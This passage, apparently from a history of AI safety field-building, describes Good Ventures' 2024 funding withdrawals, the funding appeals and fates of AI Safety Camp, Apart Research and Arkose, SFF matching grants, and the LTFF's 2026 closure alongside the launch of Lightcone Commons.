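He had first tried to address the problem one grant at a time. But his impression of a grant when it was made predicted poorly whether he would later regret it, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on it. He therefore chose broad exclusions, knowing that they would rule out some good work. An organisation in an excluded area could not easily regain funding by showing better results for the money, as an applicant just below a funding bar might.

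Some readers thought this was how philanthropy should work. One argued that the best projects in the abandoned areas would probably find donors who fully believed in them, which would be healthier than support from a reluctant donor. Habryka thought the excluded work was central to the intellectual community that had produced most of the movement's achievements, and that this work had attracted other major donors, including Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that the interest of Tallinn and the others had depended on it.

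### Which areas lost support

In November, Tremlett (2024) noted in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of the areas or organisations affected. Moskovitz had said in June that he preferred to explain less, because critics used each additional detail against him. Other donors who wanted to fill the gaps had to piece together a list from scattered comments.

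Berger named only digital minds, research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. His staff had wanted to explore it as a new area, so Good Ventures was mainly refusing to expand. The grantee Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and another grantee, Wild Animal Initiative, described the effect on its own budget.

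The limits on political work caused the most argument. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. Zachary Robinson, who headed the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied "This is false" but gave no evidence. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, writing as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, said Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundary was fuzzy but far from the one Habryka had described, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors.

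Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* records $423,500 in July 2024 for AI safety policy work at a right-of-centre think tank. An exit grant is a funder's last payment to a grantee it is leaving. The entry gives no reason for the exit, but the date and subject lend some further support to Muehlhauser's account.

| Area | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger's statement | Strong |
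| Invertebrate and wild animal welfare | Reports from two grantees; Moskovitz's comments on insects | Strong |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy | Muehlhauser's statement; an exit grant | Strong that a limit existed, weak on how far it went |
| Parts of the rationality community | Habryka's list; Moskovitz's comments; exit grants to camps | Fairly strong, with unclear boundaries |
| Research on humanity's very long-term prospects | Habryka's list; a partial reopening in 2025 | Moderate |
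| Human genetic engineering | Habryka's list | Weak |

Of the areas Habryka said Good Ventures had excluded, the rationality community matters most for training. Its members, who gather around his site LessWrong, try to reason more accurately, and many early AI safety researchers came from the community. Several of the organisations he said had lost support ran camps or workshops. Moskovitz objected to the community's tolerance of people whose other opinions he found repellent, and wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it, even if its work did more good than harm.

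### Two organisations that ran youth camps

None of these accounts mentions a program that Good Ventures withdrew from whose main purpose was to prepare people for work in AI safety. The nearest cases are the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week camp for high-school students, and FABRIC, a Czech organisation that runs rationality camps for talented young people. Both taught general reasoning and, like the Atlas Fellowship that the Future Fund had supported, could lead participants towards AI safety without training them for it.

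When Open Philanthropy funded SPARC, it hoped the camp would encourage students to work on effective altruism and on reducing catastrophic risks. Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, a copy of the grant record, lists $700,000 over two years. After those two years, Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* recorded an exit grant of $180,000 in August 2024, which would last about six months at the earlier rate of $350,000 a year.

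FABRIC's exit is more surprising because it had just received a long grant. In February 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,436,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record for FABRIC. Nine months later, by the date in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC*, Open Philanthropy recommended an exit grant of $582,000, which it described as about one year of operating money. If FABRIC kept the earlier grant and the exit grant extended it, the organisation had until roughly early 2027 to find other donors. Open Philanthropy made the two-year commitment four months before the June announcement, which suggests that its grantmakers had not expected the change and fits Berger's apology.

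Neither exit entry mentions the June decision, and the label alone cannot establish a connection, because Open Philanthropy had already used it in 2023 for a $370,000 grant towards Lightcone's work other than LessWrong. The decision probably did end support for both camp organisations, given the timing, Moskovitz's comments about the rationality community, and Habryka's statement that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund them. Habryka also named the Center for Applied Rationality, which had received SPARC's 2022 grant, and Epistea, which runs projects in Prague.

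According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy could not fund an organisation that worked in an excluded area, even for a separate AI safety project, unless the excluded work was a very small part of what it did. He said several staff members had confirmed this to him. Moskovitz did not dispute that he had used "broad strokes", but he did not set out the rule. A training program that also ran rationality workshops therefore had reason to fear losing its whole grant.

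### The higher bar for everyone else

Programs outside the exited areas faced a less visible change. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for how much good a grant must do for its cost. The new bar also took into account the founders' time and worry, so two programs with the same budget and results could now have different chances of being funded.

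Suppose a fellowship places students with machine learning researchers, and another program of the same size also organises public campaigns against AI companies. The fellowship will probably need little of a donor's attention after the first grant. The second program may cause complaints, press questions and political disputes, and a donor who feels responsible for every grant has to consider them all. If the donor refuses to fund it for this reason, its organisers might never find out why.

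How often this happened is unknown. Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought it was a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge". His answer is good evidence that the constraint was real, but he was speaking about all causes, so it does not show how much AI safety training was affected.

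The higher bar is also relevant to a question Remmelt Ellen had raised a few months earlier: whether his public criticism of Open Philanthropy had hurt AI Safety Camp's chances. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics but guessed that Good Ventures was much less willing. Neither gave an example of a training program that had lost funding because of such criticism.

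Organisations that lost support had to seek other funding, often from donors that small programs were already asking. In late 2024 Lightcone sought about $3 million for the next 12 months, about two and a half times what Manifund's regrantors gave to all projects that year. Its appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, cited "a shifting funding landscape". Habryka also listed the LTFF among the organisations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. As one of the fund's managers, he was well placed to know, but he described parts of his wider account as speculation.

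One participant in the June discussion worried that the movement had spent years building a large pipeline of AI safety researchers and might not have the money to support them all. The same person thought nonprofits would struggle to find more donors, because a typical grantee receives $200,000 for work that costs $200,000 and has nothing left for fundraising. Growing companies often spend 20% to 60% of their costs on sales and marketing. The comparison is rough, but AI Safety Camp's budgets had also included no separate money for finding the next donor.

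### How much other donors replaced

In mid-November 2024, Muehlhauser posted a reply to what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. He wrote that his team and its colleagues advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year they had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from these donors, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently exited. The donors declined most individual recommendations, he said, but an organisation that Open Philanthropy recommended to several of them often found funding eventually.

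Habryka thought the post understated the change. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. He thought grants that Good Ventures would not make depended on a loose group of donors with their own preferences. He also thought these grants usually went unfunded, but he was less sure of this and would not have been very surprised if 60% of recommendations for them succeeded.

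Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024 would be above 90%, with a trusted third party as judge. He wanted to count outside money only to the extent that Open Philanthropy's advice had caused the gift. He conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less well.

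Muehlhauser did not take the bet but linked to one example, apparently the Lead Exposure Action Fund, a pool of more than $100 million from several donors to fight lead poisoning. Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with about half of the outside money in it, or roughly $10 million a year. At that rate, bringing Good Ventures' share down to 95% would take three such funds a year, and Habryka did not think three existed.

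A few months later, Open Philanthropy reported that other funders had accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. This contradicts Habryka's estimate if every outside dollar counts in full, but his definition counts outside money only to the extent that Open Philanthropy deserves credit for it. If that credit is a fraction *c*, and Good Ventures' own money counts in full, Good Ventures' share is about 85 / (85 + 15*c*).

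| Credit for outside donors' money | Good Ventures' share of influenced giving |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 30% | 95% |

Habryka would have won the bet with the 50% credit he gave for the lead fund, although his 95% estimate would have been too high. Muehlhauser was right that other donors had become significant.

The 15% may also overstate other donors' share in a normal year. It covers money "raised or directed", and the lead fund had raised $104 million to spend over four years. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of the fund, so other donors would have given around $83 million. If Good Ventures gave $600 million in 2024, 15% of the total would be about $106 million. If Open Philanthropy counted the whole fund that year, it could therefore account for most of the outside money.

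Even an exact total for all causes would not show organisers what they most needed to know, how much went to AI safety training, because it would include money for other causes such as lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy would have to publish the AI safety training grants that each donor made on its advice, with the amounts, and the recommendations that donors declined. Deciding which gifts would have happened anyway would still require judgment, but the amounts and refusals are matters of record.

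The public grants database can't supply this. It generally leaves out money from other donors, partly because Open Philanthropy does not want undue credit for their giving. The database is almost identical to Good Ventures' own, so adding up its entries would show nearly all the money coming from Good Ventures, regardless of whether Habryka or Muehlhauser was right.

Grantees' accounts could show whether the organisations Good Ventures stopped funding replaced the lost money. The best-documented replacements were in animal welfare, where another foundation, The Navigation Fund, filled Wild Animal Initiative's funding gap through 2026 and committed to sustaining Rethink Priorities' insect work for the same period. Muehlhauser did not name the organisations he had in mind. SPARC's and FABRIC's income by donor before and after 2024 would show whether the camps also replaced their lost funding.

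### What Open Philanthropy offered for training

While Good Ventures was leaving some areas, Open Philanthropy was seeking more proposals in others. In 2024 its capacity-building team, which funds efforts to help people start working on catastrophic risks, opened two public calls for proposals. One was for work that prepares people and institutions to deal with risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world profoundly. The other was for programs and events on catastrophic risks more broadly. A training program could apply to either without already knowing a grantmaker.

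Some of the resulting grants were small. Open Philanthropy used the AI call to give AI Safety Hungary $22,450 for seminars, career guidance and fellowships that local groups ran. It separately recommended $42,807 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative to run a cybersecurity bootcamp for students interested in AI safety. The LTFF had specialised in grants of this size, so Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was now also serving some applicants who once had few places to apply.

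Established programs received much more. Alongside FABRIC's exit grant, Open Philanthropy listed £686,000 (about $866,000) for Pivotal Research's student fellowships. In November 2024, the month of FABRIC's exit, it also recommended $496,000 for the Global Challenges Project's student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. Both grants were larger than SPARC's last payment and funded training more closely tied to particular risks.

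The largest of these capacity-building grants was $16.75 million, which Open Philanthropy listed for Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The grant covered running costs as well as programs, so it can't all count as spending on training. Open Philanthropy also listed $999,000 for Training for Good, to cover its operating costs and the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI. An Open Philanthropy newsletter announced grants to ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses.

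Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI risk had gone to developing talent and to basic research, because the risks were too uncertain to justify betting on particular interventions. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy praised the graduates of four research mentorship programs it funded (MATS, the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA-AI). The review shows that Good Ventures' withdrawal from parts of the rationality community did not extend to AI safety training in general, but it gives no total for training from which to calculate how much this spending rose or fell.

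Open Philanthropy was also trying to increase spending on the research that many graduates hoped to do. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety projects in 2024 and concluded that it was spending too slowly. It blamed difficulty in hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants, which had made it slow to notice that the research was becoming more productive. It had offered no open call for such work in 2023. A new call early in 2025, handled by a new team, aimed to give out at least $40 million within a few months.

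An applicant that did not suit Good Ventures could still apply to some of these calls, because Open Philanthropy would pass strong proposals to other donors. The outside money moved in 2024 had shown that this offer had some value. But such an applicant had to wait for two uncertain decisions, first from Open Philanthropy's staff and then from a donor who did not have to follow their advice.

### The partial reopening of October 2025

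On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy updated Berger's announcement to say that Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. It was also open to a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Except for digital minds, it would judge proposals in these areas case by case until it had clearer rules.

Open Philanthropy did not consider this a very large change in practice, because it could by then send promising proposals to other donors. It was still deciding whether to hold a public call for work on digital minds. The update did not mention the rationality community or the youth camps, and FABRIC's exit grant dated from almost a year earlier.

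## Repeated appeals, late 2024 to early 2026

AI Safety Camp's organisers were already appealing for money to run its eleventh edition when the tenth opened in January 2025. Two other organisations made urgent appeals later that year. Apart Research, which runs weekend research sprints and fellowships, announced that its funding would end in June. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning specialists to AI safety, warned that it might close within weeks. The camp raised enough for another edition and Apart stayed open, but Arkose closed.

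### Four budgets for the eleventh edition

Ellen had started asking for this money in mid-2024, as soon as he had found enough for the tenth edition's salaries. He told donors that steady support from them would let the camp run reliably. On 4 December, AI Safety Camp included the eleventh edition's salaries in its request for stipends. The full appeal, *Funding Case* (Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024), followed on 23 December and set out what the camp could do with four different sums.

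| Sum raised | What the organisers would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Help 10 projects, without an official edition |
| $40,000 | Run a full edition with 25 projects |
| $70,000 | Add a third organiser and run 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Run 40 projects and pay stipends |

Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, would coordinate the research projects, and Ellen would coordinate those that aimed to restrict AI development. Linsefors was taking a break and would only advise. She said she still thought the camp was great but was tired of organising it, as she usually was after running the same event a few times.

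The two lower budgets relied on about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. With another $15,000 from donors, Ellen and Kralisch would receive $18,000 each. With $40,000 from donors, they would receive $30,500 each. In both cases, their salaries would use up the donations and the surplus.

The organisers acknowledged that many programs now trained newcomers, and that the field had a greater need for salaries and good management. But they expected institutions to take AI risks more seriously and perhaps create many more jobs, which the camp could help fill if it survived. Applications had also risen by 65%, by the organisers' count, to 405 for the tenth edition's 32 projects.

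By 21 January 2025, donors had pledged $6,000 to AI Safety Camp, which would receive nothing unless pledges reached $15,000 by 1 February. The camp warned that its team would probably move on to other work if the appeal failed. Ellen thought donations were arriving faster than a year earlier, when he had asked Manifund for two more weeks to save the tenth edition.

The appeal passed its minimum, and the total on Ellen's page, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, later reached $45,115 from 24 donations. Lucius Bushnaq, the Apollo researcher who had helped save the tenth edition, gave $5,500. Some of the money came months after the deadline, so the camp may not have had the full $40,000 when the organisers had to decide on the next edition.

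They went ahead, and the camp ran more projects than planned under the $40,000 budget. Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals, and Ellen was preparing about 10 projects in his own area. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, a listing for prospective participants, shows 27 public projects running between 10 January and 27 April 2026. The camp had not replaced Linsefors when Ellen and Kralisch chose these projects. It had a new grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so the public appeal alone did not pay for the edition.

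### What the stipends were worth

Most of the $300,000 request was for stipends. The $230,000 difference between the two highest budgets would cover stipends for 40 leads and about 150 team members, at the rates in the camp's 2023 request and including a 9% administrative fee. Only participants who said the money would help would receive a stipend.

One reader suspected that stipends accounted for more than 80% of the cost and less than 20% of the benefit. An organiser calculated that stipends made up 76% of the full budget and agreed that they probably provided not much more than 20% of the value. On these rough figures, a dollar spent on running the camp did about 13 times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends.

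The organiser still wanted to pay stipends if a donor would fund them. He or she thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably good value, but that it would be better to save the rest of the money for future camps. The camp prioritised research leads, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. For the tenth edition, stipends for these groups would have cost up to $36,000, $28,000 and $78,000 respectively, and the camp did not have the money for the last group.

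The average covers large differences between participants. Chris Leong, who had led a project, said his stipend reduced his financial worries and let him concentrate on the work. Going without a stipend would be even worse for someone who needs the money to take part at all. But the organisers' estimate means that the $300,000 target made the camp look much further from the funding it needed than it was. With $6,000 in pledges, the camp had 2% of its goal but 15% of the $40,000 it needed for a full edition.

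### Donors' doubts about the projects

Austin Chen, who had approved the camp's previous grant for Manifund, donated $1,000 but hesitated to give much more, partly because of the projects that aimed to stop or pause AI development. He disliked the polarisation he thought they caused and said that, if he had to choose a side, he might well prefer AGI sooner. He also wondered why other donors weren't keener, but stressed that he had looked into the camp only briefly and didn't hold any of these views strongly.

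Ellen answered that the camp had hosted about five stop or pause projects in each of the last two years, and about five times as many other projects. But he hoped for more stop or pause projects in 2026. He argued that slower development would give alignment researchers more time, and worried that some technical safety work helped companies make dangerous systems look safe. Some former participants had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, which he considered a reason not to donate to the camp. Linsefors also supported the stop and pause projects.

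This gave donors on both sides of the argument something to object to. Another reader had heard that the camp's scope was too broad, and suggested letting donors pay for research but not advocacy, or the reverse. Ellen replied that the organisers spent more than half their time on communication and logistics for everyone. She added that earmarked stipends would be a burden to administer, and that separate fundraising could set parts of the camp against each other.

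By late 2025 the organisers of AI Safety Camp had changed their minds, and in a donation drive for the coming edition they let donors of at least $5,000 choose an area of work. Of the first $20,000, two donors gave $15,000 in total for stop and pause projects, which Chen had doubts about, and one gave $5,000 without conditions. Three donors are too few to show what most supporters wanted, but Ellen's part of the camp clearly attracted some donors as well as putting others off.

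Donations earmarked for research can also indirectly fund advocacy. If the camp would have funded the research anyway, the organisers can put the unrestricted money they save towards advocacy. A donor who objected strongly to the advocacy would therefore still have a reason to give elsewhere.

### SFF's grant and its conditions

In the year before the eleventh-edition appeal, SFF gave the camp only $30,000 in quick speculation grants and no main grant, according to the organisers. They received two comments, one from "a big believer in this project" and one explaining that about 100 projects had overwhelmed the fund and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationality community. The camp's organisers are the only source for this explanation, but it directly links Good Ventures' withdrawal to a training program's difficulty raising money from another funder.

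The fund offered much more in its 2025 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, more than four times what the camp raised through its public appeal. Of this, $90,000 was unconditional, including a $20,000 speculation grant awarded earlier. Jaan Tallinn pledged the other $110,000 as matching funds and wouldAdd a dollar for each dollar that other donors gave by 31 March 2026.

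SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a main track and two specialised ones, called Fairness and Freedom. The three recommenders in the Freedom Track recommended the camp's entire $200,000. The camp also benefited from that track's larger than expected budget, as its recommenders directed $13.99 million in all, when the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million.

Two of the three recommenders made their names public. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had already praised the camp, and the organisers quoted him at the top of their appeals. Nell Watson had donated $200 to the eleventh edition and credited the camp with supporting her projects over several cohorts. SFF published its recommendations by track, so it is unclear whether either of them backed the grant. The grant fits the S-process's preference for projects that excite at least one recommender.

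SFF introduced the matching pledges that year to attract more donors and make its grantees less dependent on its own process. Applicants who accepted a pledge received a boost in the calculation that set the grants, so the camp had a good reason to accept one. But the organisers would then have to make another appeal and raise $110,000, well over twice what they had raised for the eleventh edition, to collect everything the fund had recommended.

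They told donors that SFF would otherwise keep the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. Each matching dollar therefore added value only to the extent that the camp was a better use of it than whatever Tallinn would have funded later. The same reasoning applied to Open Philanthropy's earlier match for the LTFF.

Twenty-eight other organisations, many in the same field, received matching pledges in the same round. PIBBSS was recommended for $1,014,000, of which all but $20,000 depended on outside gifts. FABRIC, one of the camp organisations that had received an exit grant from Open Philanthropy, could receive $85,000, including $75,000 in matching. Unless the pledges attracted new donors, these organisations would be competing for the same existing donors.

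### Apart Research's campaign to stay open

Apart was much larger than AI Safety Camp and paid staff year-round. By its own count, more than 3,500 people had taken part in its research sprints, weekend events where teams try out a research idea. The most promising teams could continue in a four-week program, and then in a part-time fellowship of three to six months, which had supported 105 people.

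In its Manifund appeal, Apart Research asked for $954,800 to run for 12 months. Most of this, $691,200, would pay the salaries of the equivalent of eight full-time staff. It also set smaller targets of $477,400 to last until the end of the year and $238,700 to last three months. With $120,000, Apart would survive in some form but would have to cut staff and all its programs.

Three weeks before the appeal closed on 30 June 2025, donors had offered $346. In an EA Forum post, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a donor who had given Apart about $300 in December 2024 asked whether it had lost a major grant, why it had no reserve, and whether it had hired too quickly.

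Apart's co-founder gave an unusually detailed answer. He said Apart had expected a grant from the LTFF because it had done more with its previous grant than it had promised. By his account, Apart's application was rated second-highest among those its LTFF evaluator handled, but the fund did not have enough money for a grant that large. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped, and its reviews were too shallow for Apart to address its doubts. Slow replies from funders then left little time for a public campaign.

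Neither funder's side of this is public. The account of the LTFF is still plausible, because its March 2024 grant to Apart was already more than half of what the LTFF spent in an average month. A funder with that budget could rate an organisation highly and still be unable to support it at this scale.

The co-founder accepted part of the blame. Apart had based its growth plans on the rise in its funding between 2022 and 2024, and had assumed that donors would give more as AI became more capable, but the rise did not continue in 2025. He thought Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer, although faster progress in AI was a reason to grow. The $954,800 budget was about 40% more than the $680,000 Apart had raised in the previous 12 months.

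His answer also shows why having many funders did not protect the organisation. Apart had research grants, event sponsors and donated computing power, and it raised money for particular research projects fairly easily. Most of that money was restricted to work the donor had chosen. For its other work, including the training programs, Apart depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF, much like organisations with far fewer funders.

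The $135,000 that Apart Research raised on Manifund in 2025 would cover about seven weeks of its proposed budget, though its total was probably higher because it also collected donations through its own website. In November 2025 Apart was still running sprints and fellowships and described itself as "operating at capacity". The Manifund donations could not have funded the full program for that long, so it must have found other money or reduced its costs. It was also asking for donations again, this time of $1,000 to $12,500, to support more of its qualified applicants.

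### Arkose's closure

Arkose's staff held individual calls with professors, research engineers and other machine learning professionals rather than running a course or fellowship. On the calls, they explained the risks from AI and suggested ways to get involved. They found most of these professionals by emailing people who had papers accepted at leading conferences. Arkose judged that 46% of those it found this way knew nothing about AI safety before the call.

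Arkose needed $200,000 on top of its remaining money to stay open for a year. It expected to hold 300 to 800 calls in that time, at a cost to new donors of $250 to $670 per call. Several funders had told Arkose that it fell just short of their bar.

Arkose would accept donations only if they added up to enough for it to continue. A reader suggested Manifund, and Arkose posted a request there with a minimum of $200,000. One person was interested in pledging $8,000 if the total came close. Arkose later withdrew the request.

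In its closing notice, Arkose reported 311 calls between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% of participants who answered a survey straight after the call, 78% said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. The calls therefore had this effect, by participants' own account, on at least 126 people, or about 41% of the total. The survey measured what people felt after one conversation. A funder might reasonably have wanted to know how many later changed jobs or published safety research, and a reader asked about this in the comments.

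Arkose had spent a year applying to every major funder interested in such work, and to several minor ones. At least one of them, SFF, had funded it before, according to Arkose's founder. The funders now gave little feedback, and often none. When asked why they had lost interest, the team guessed that they worried a poor first contact would put senior researchers off AI safety. Arkose decided not to redesign its work around such guesses while its money ran out.

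### Why the appeals kept coming

The three organisations needed very different sums to continue, and the organisation with the smallest minimum came closest to its goal.

| Appeal | Full request | Least needed to continue its programs | Raised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, eleventh edition | $300,000 | $40,000 | $45,115 | Ran from January to April 2026 |
| Apart Research | $954,800 | $238,700 | $135,000 on Manifund | Still running in November 2025 |
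| Arkose | $200,000 | $200,000 | One conditional offer of $8,000 | Closed |

AI Safety Camp has to appeal every year because each appeal funds only one edition. Under the $40,000 budget, the camp would have spent its last surplus on two salaries, leaving nothing for the next edition even if the appeal had fully succeeded. The organisers also had no guaranteed pay between editions, and each winter they had to choose between waiting for donors and looking for other work. Even for the $15,000 version, they would commit only if the money meant they would not need new jobs in 2025.

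Ellen thought this instability made the camp worse. The two editions he considered weakest had run on very little money, but his burnout during one and the start of the pandemic during the other may also explain their weakness. He argued more convincingly that organisers who know they will be paid next year can plan for that year.

Apart and Arkose also had very little in reserve, though they did not run in yearly editions. Apart was due to run out of money in the same month it made its public appeal, and Arkose had only weeks of funding left. An organisation in this position cannot wait for a slow funder or revise and resubmit a rejected application. Apart's growth made the problem worse, because a larger payroll uses up reserves faster.

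Some of the difficulty came from donors waiting for one another. Chen gave less partly because others had not given more. Another donor, who was equally confused, offered the camp $500. The camp's $15,000 minimum reassured him because he would be charged only if others offered about 30 times as much as he had. That minimum was low enough for this to work. Arkose's minimum was so high that its one interested supporter would have covered just 4% of it, although a lower minimum might only have delayed Arkose's closure by a few months.

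Some funders had examined Arkose and judged that it fell just short, so waiting cannot fully explain the shortfalls. Better coordination among these funders would not have helped unless at least one changed its mind. Bushnaq believed the camp's usual funders had repeatedly misjudged it. He had the impression from Linsefors that, before the first edition, most people had told the organisers an AI safety training program was unnecessary. The appeals look the same whether small donors sustained a good program that funders had repeatedly misjudged or a weak one that funders had judged correctly.

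### The twelfth edition

In its next appeal, for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp tried to address its lack of reserves. It asked for $126,000 to cover salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. This was about twice the eleventh edition's basic budget of $61,000. Another $54,000, for a total of $180,000, would provide runway and let the organisers look for a third colleague.

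SFF matched these donations until 31 March 2026, but only if donors sent the camp a receipt and let the fund contact them to confirm the gift. When the appeal opened on Manifund, $90,000 of the $110,000 match was left, and when AI Safety Camp posted it on the EA Forum, $50,000 was left. Donors had by then claimed $60,000, more than the total raised on Manifund for the eleventh edition.

The camp's last three editions all began in January. If it keeps to that schedule, the twelfth will open in January 2027. It is unclear whether the organisers have raised enough to run it.

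## The Long-Term Future Fund closes as new donors arrive, 2026

On 11 August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that it was closing. Small training programs lost one of the few funders that accepted applications from anyone at any time. The fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. According to its own reports, it paid out about half of that money between January 2022 and March 2024.

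The fund had about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023, so it was not short of money this time. That would have paid for more than seven months of grants at the rate it spent in the months after the 2023 shortfall. Grantmakers also expected much larger donations soon from people who had become rich through AI companies.

### Why the managers stepped back

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that it was closing because he and the other managers had work they considered more valuable than making grants directly. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share applications and split the cost of grants. Parikh noted that his colleagues might disagree with parts of his explanation.

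He also described friction inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds. Most of the fund's grants caused no difficulty there, but many of those he was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to political advocacy. These grants took a lot of legal work and could damage the charity's reputation, and he found himself limiting what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it.

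Few other funders made AI safety grants when the LTFF started in 2017, but by 2026 several had large programs for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building, which includes training. Closing the fund in 2023 would probably have done more harm, because small applicants had fewer alternatives then.

Parikh did not think hiring full-time staff would have solved the problem, because people who spend most of their time on AI safety work develop better judgement than full-time grantmakers, who lose touch with it. He accepted that small grants benefit from dedicated staff. The fund's history partly supports both points, since its part-time managers knew the field well but left applicants waiting an average of two months in 2023.

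Parikh did not want to pass the fund's name to a new team, because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If the new team used a different name, donors could judge it by its own grants.

### How the fund divided its last $3.7 million

The managers kept control of about $2.8 million, three quarters of the balance, for existing applications and longtermist projects. They planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so would go to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at EA Funds.

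| | Transformative AI Fund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A full-time team | Each funder, with advice from evaluators |
| Size of grants | Usually $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Depends on the funders |
| Open to individuals | Yes | Yes |
| Money at the start | About $0.9M | $15M to $25M expected in the first round |
| When it decides | At any time | About every three months, with some faster grants |

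Habryka listed about $2 million from the LTFF as part of the first round's funding. If that figure held, about $0.8 million would remain for applications the managers handled themselves.

Habryka was on both sides of this transfer, as an LTFF manager and as the person running the platform that would receive the money. He and Parikh were both evaluators in the platform's first round. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fees, or about $100,000 on $2 million. One reader welcomed the waiver but thought a more important conflict of interest remained, because in such a small field the people choosing grants would often be choosing among friends and former colleagues. The reader considered this unavoidable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

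### Lightcone Commons

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected later rounds to be about as large as the first. The platform uses the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to make its grants, and is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Applicants answer four questions and can edit their answers later. Lightcone also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. A small program could therefore reach several donors without writing a new proposal for each.

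When applications opened, the tentative commitments came to about $24.3 million.

| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M together |
| LTFF | about $2M |
| ARM Fund, another AI safety fund that Parikh manages | about $2M |
| Two individuals | about $0.3M together |

Tallinn and Moskovitz, who had financed the field for years, accounted for about 62% of this. The first round therefore did not depend on a wave of new money, though the anonymous donors may have been new. Moskovitz contributed even though he had retreated from the rationality community, in which Habryka is a central figure. On the new platform, he could choose which evaluators to follow or pick grants himself.

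The fees may also make the platform last longer than Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone receives 3% and the evaluators another 2%. On a single round of $15 million to $25 million, Lightcone's share would be $450,000 to $750,000 before discounts for large funders. Habryka had thought Lightspeed needed about $500,000 for a whole year.

An unusual training program benefits most from the fact that nobody can block another funder's grant. Most of AI Safety Camp's projects had failed to interest Habryka, but the camp would need to convince only one other evaluator with money to direct, or one donor. Zvi Mowshowitz, a first-round evaluator, had publicly praised the camp. However, Lightcone's staff give every application an initial rating from one to five stars, and a reader asked whether the staff's own preferences would influence where the money went.

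Another reader calculated that applicants might wait two to five months for a decision, which seemed slow compared with other major funders. Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two months after the first round, and that he hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027. Funders can also give chosen individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of these individuals gives a course $10,000 in December and the next round awards the course $30,000, the first $10,000 repays that individual and the course receives the other $20,000. Habryka warned that few of these fast grants would be available in the first round.

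### The case for funding organisations

Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads the Transformative AI Fund. The EA Forum entry *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates his launch announcement to 11 August, the day the LTFF announced its closure. Parikh became an adviser.

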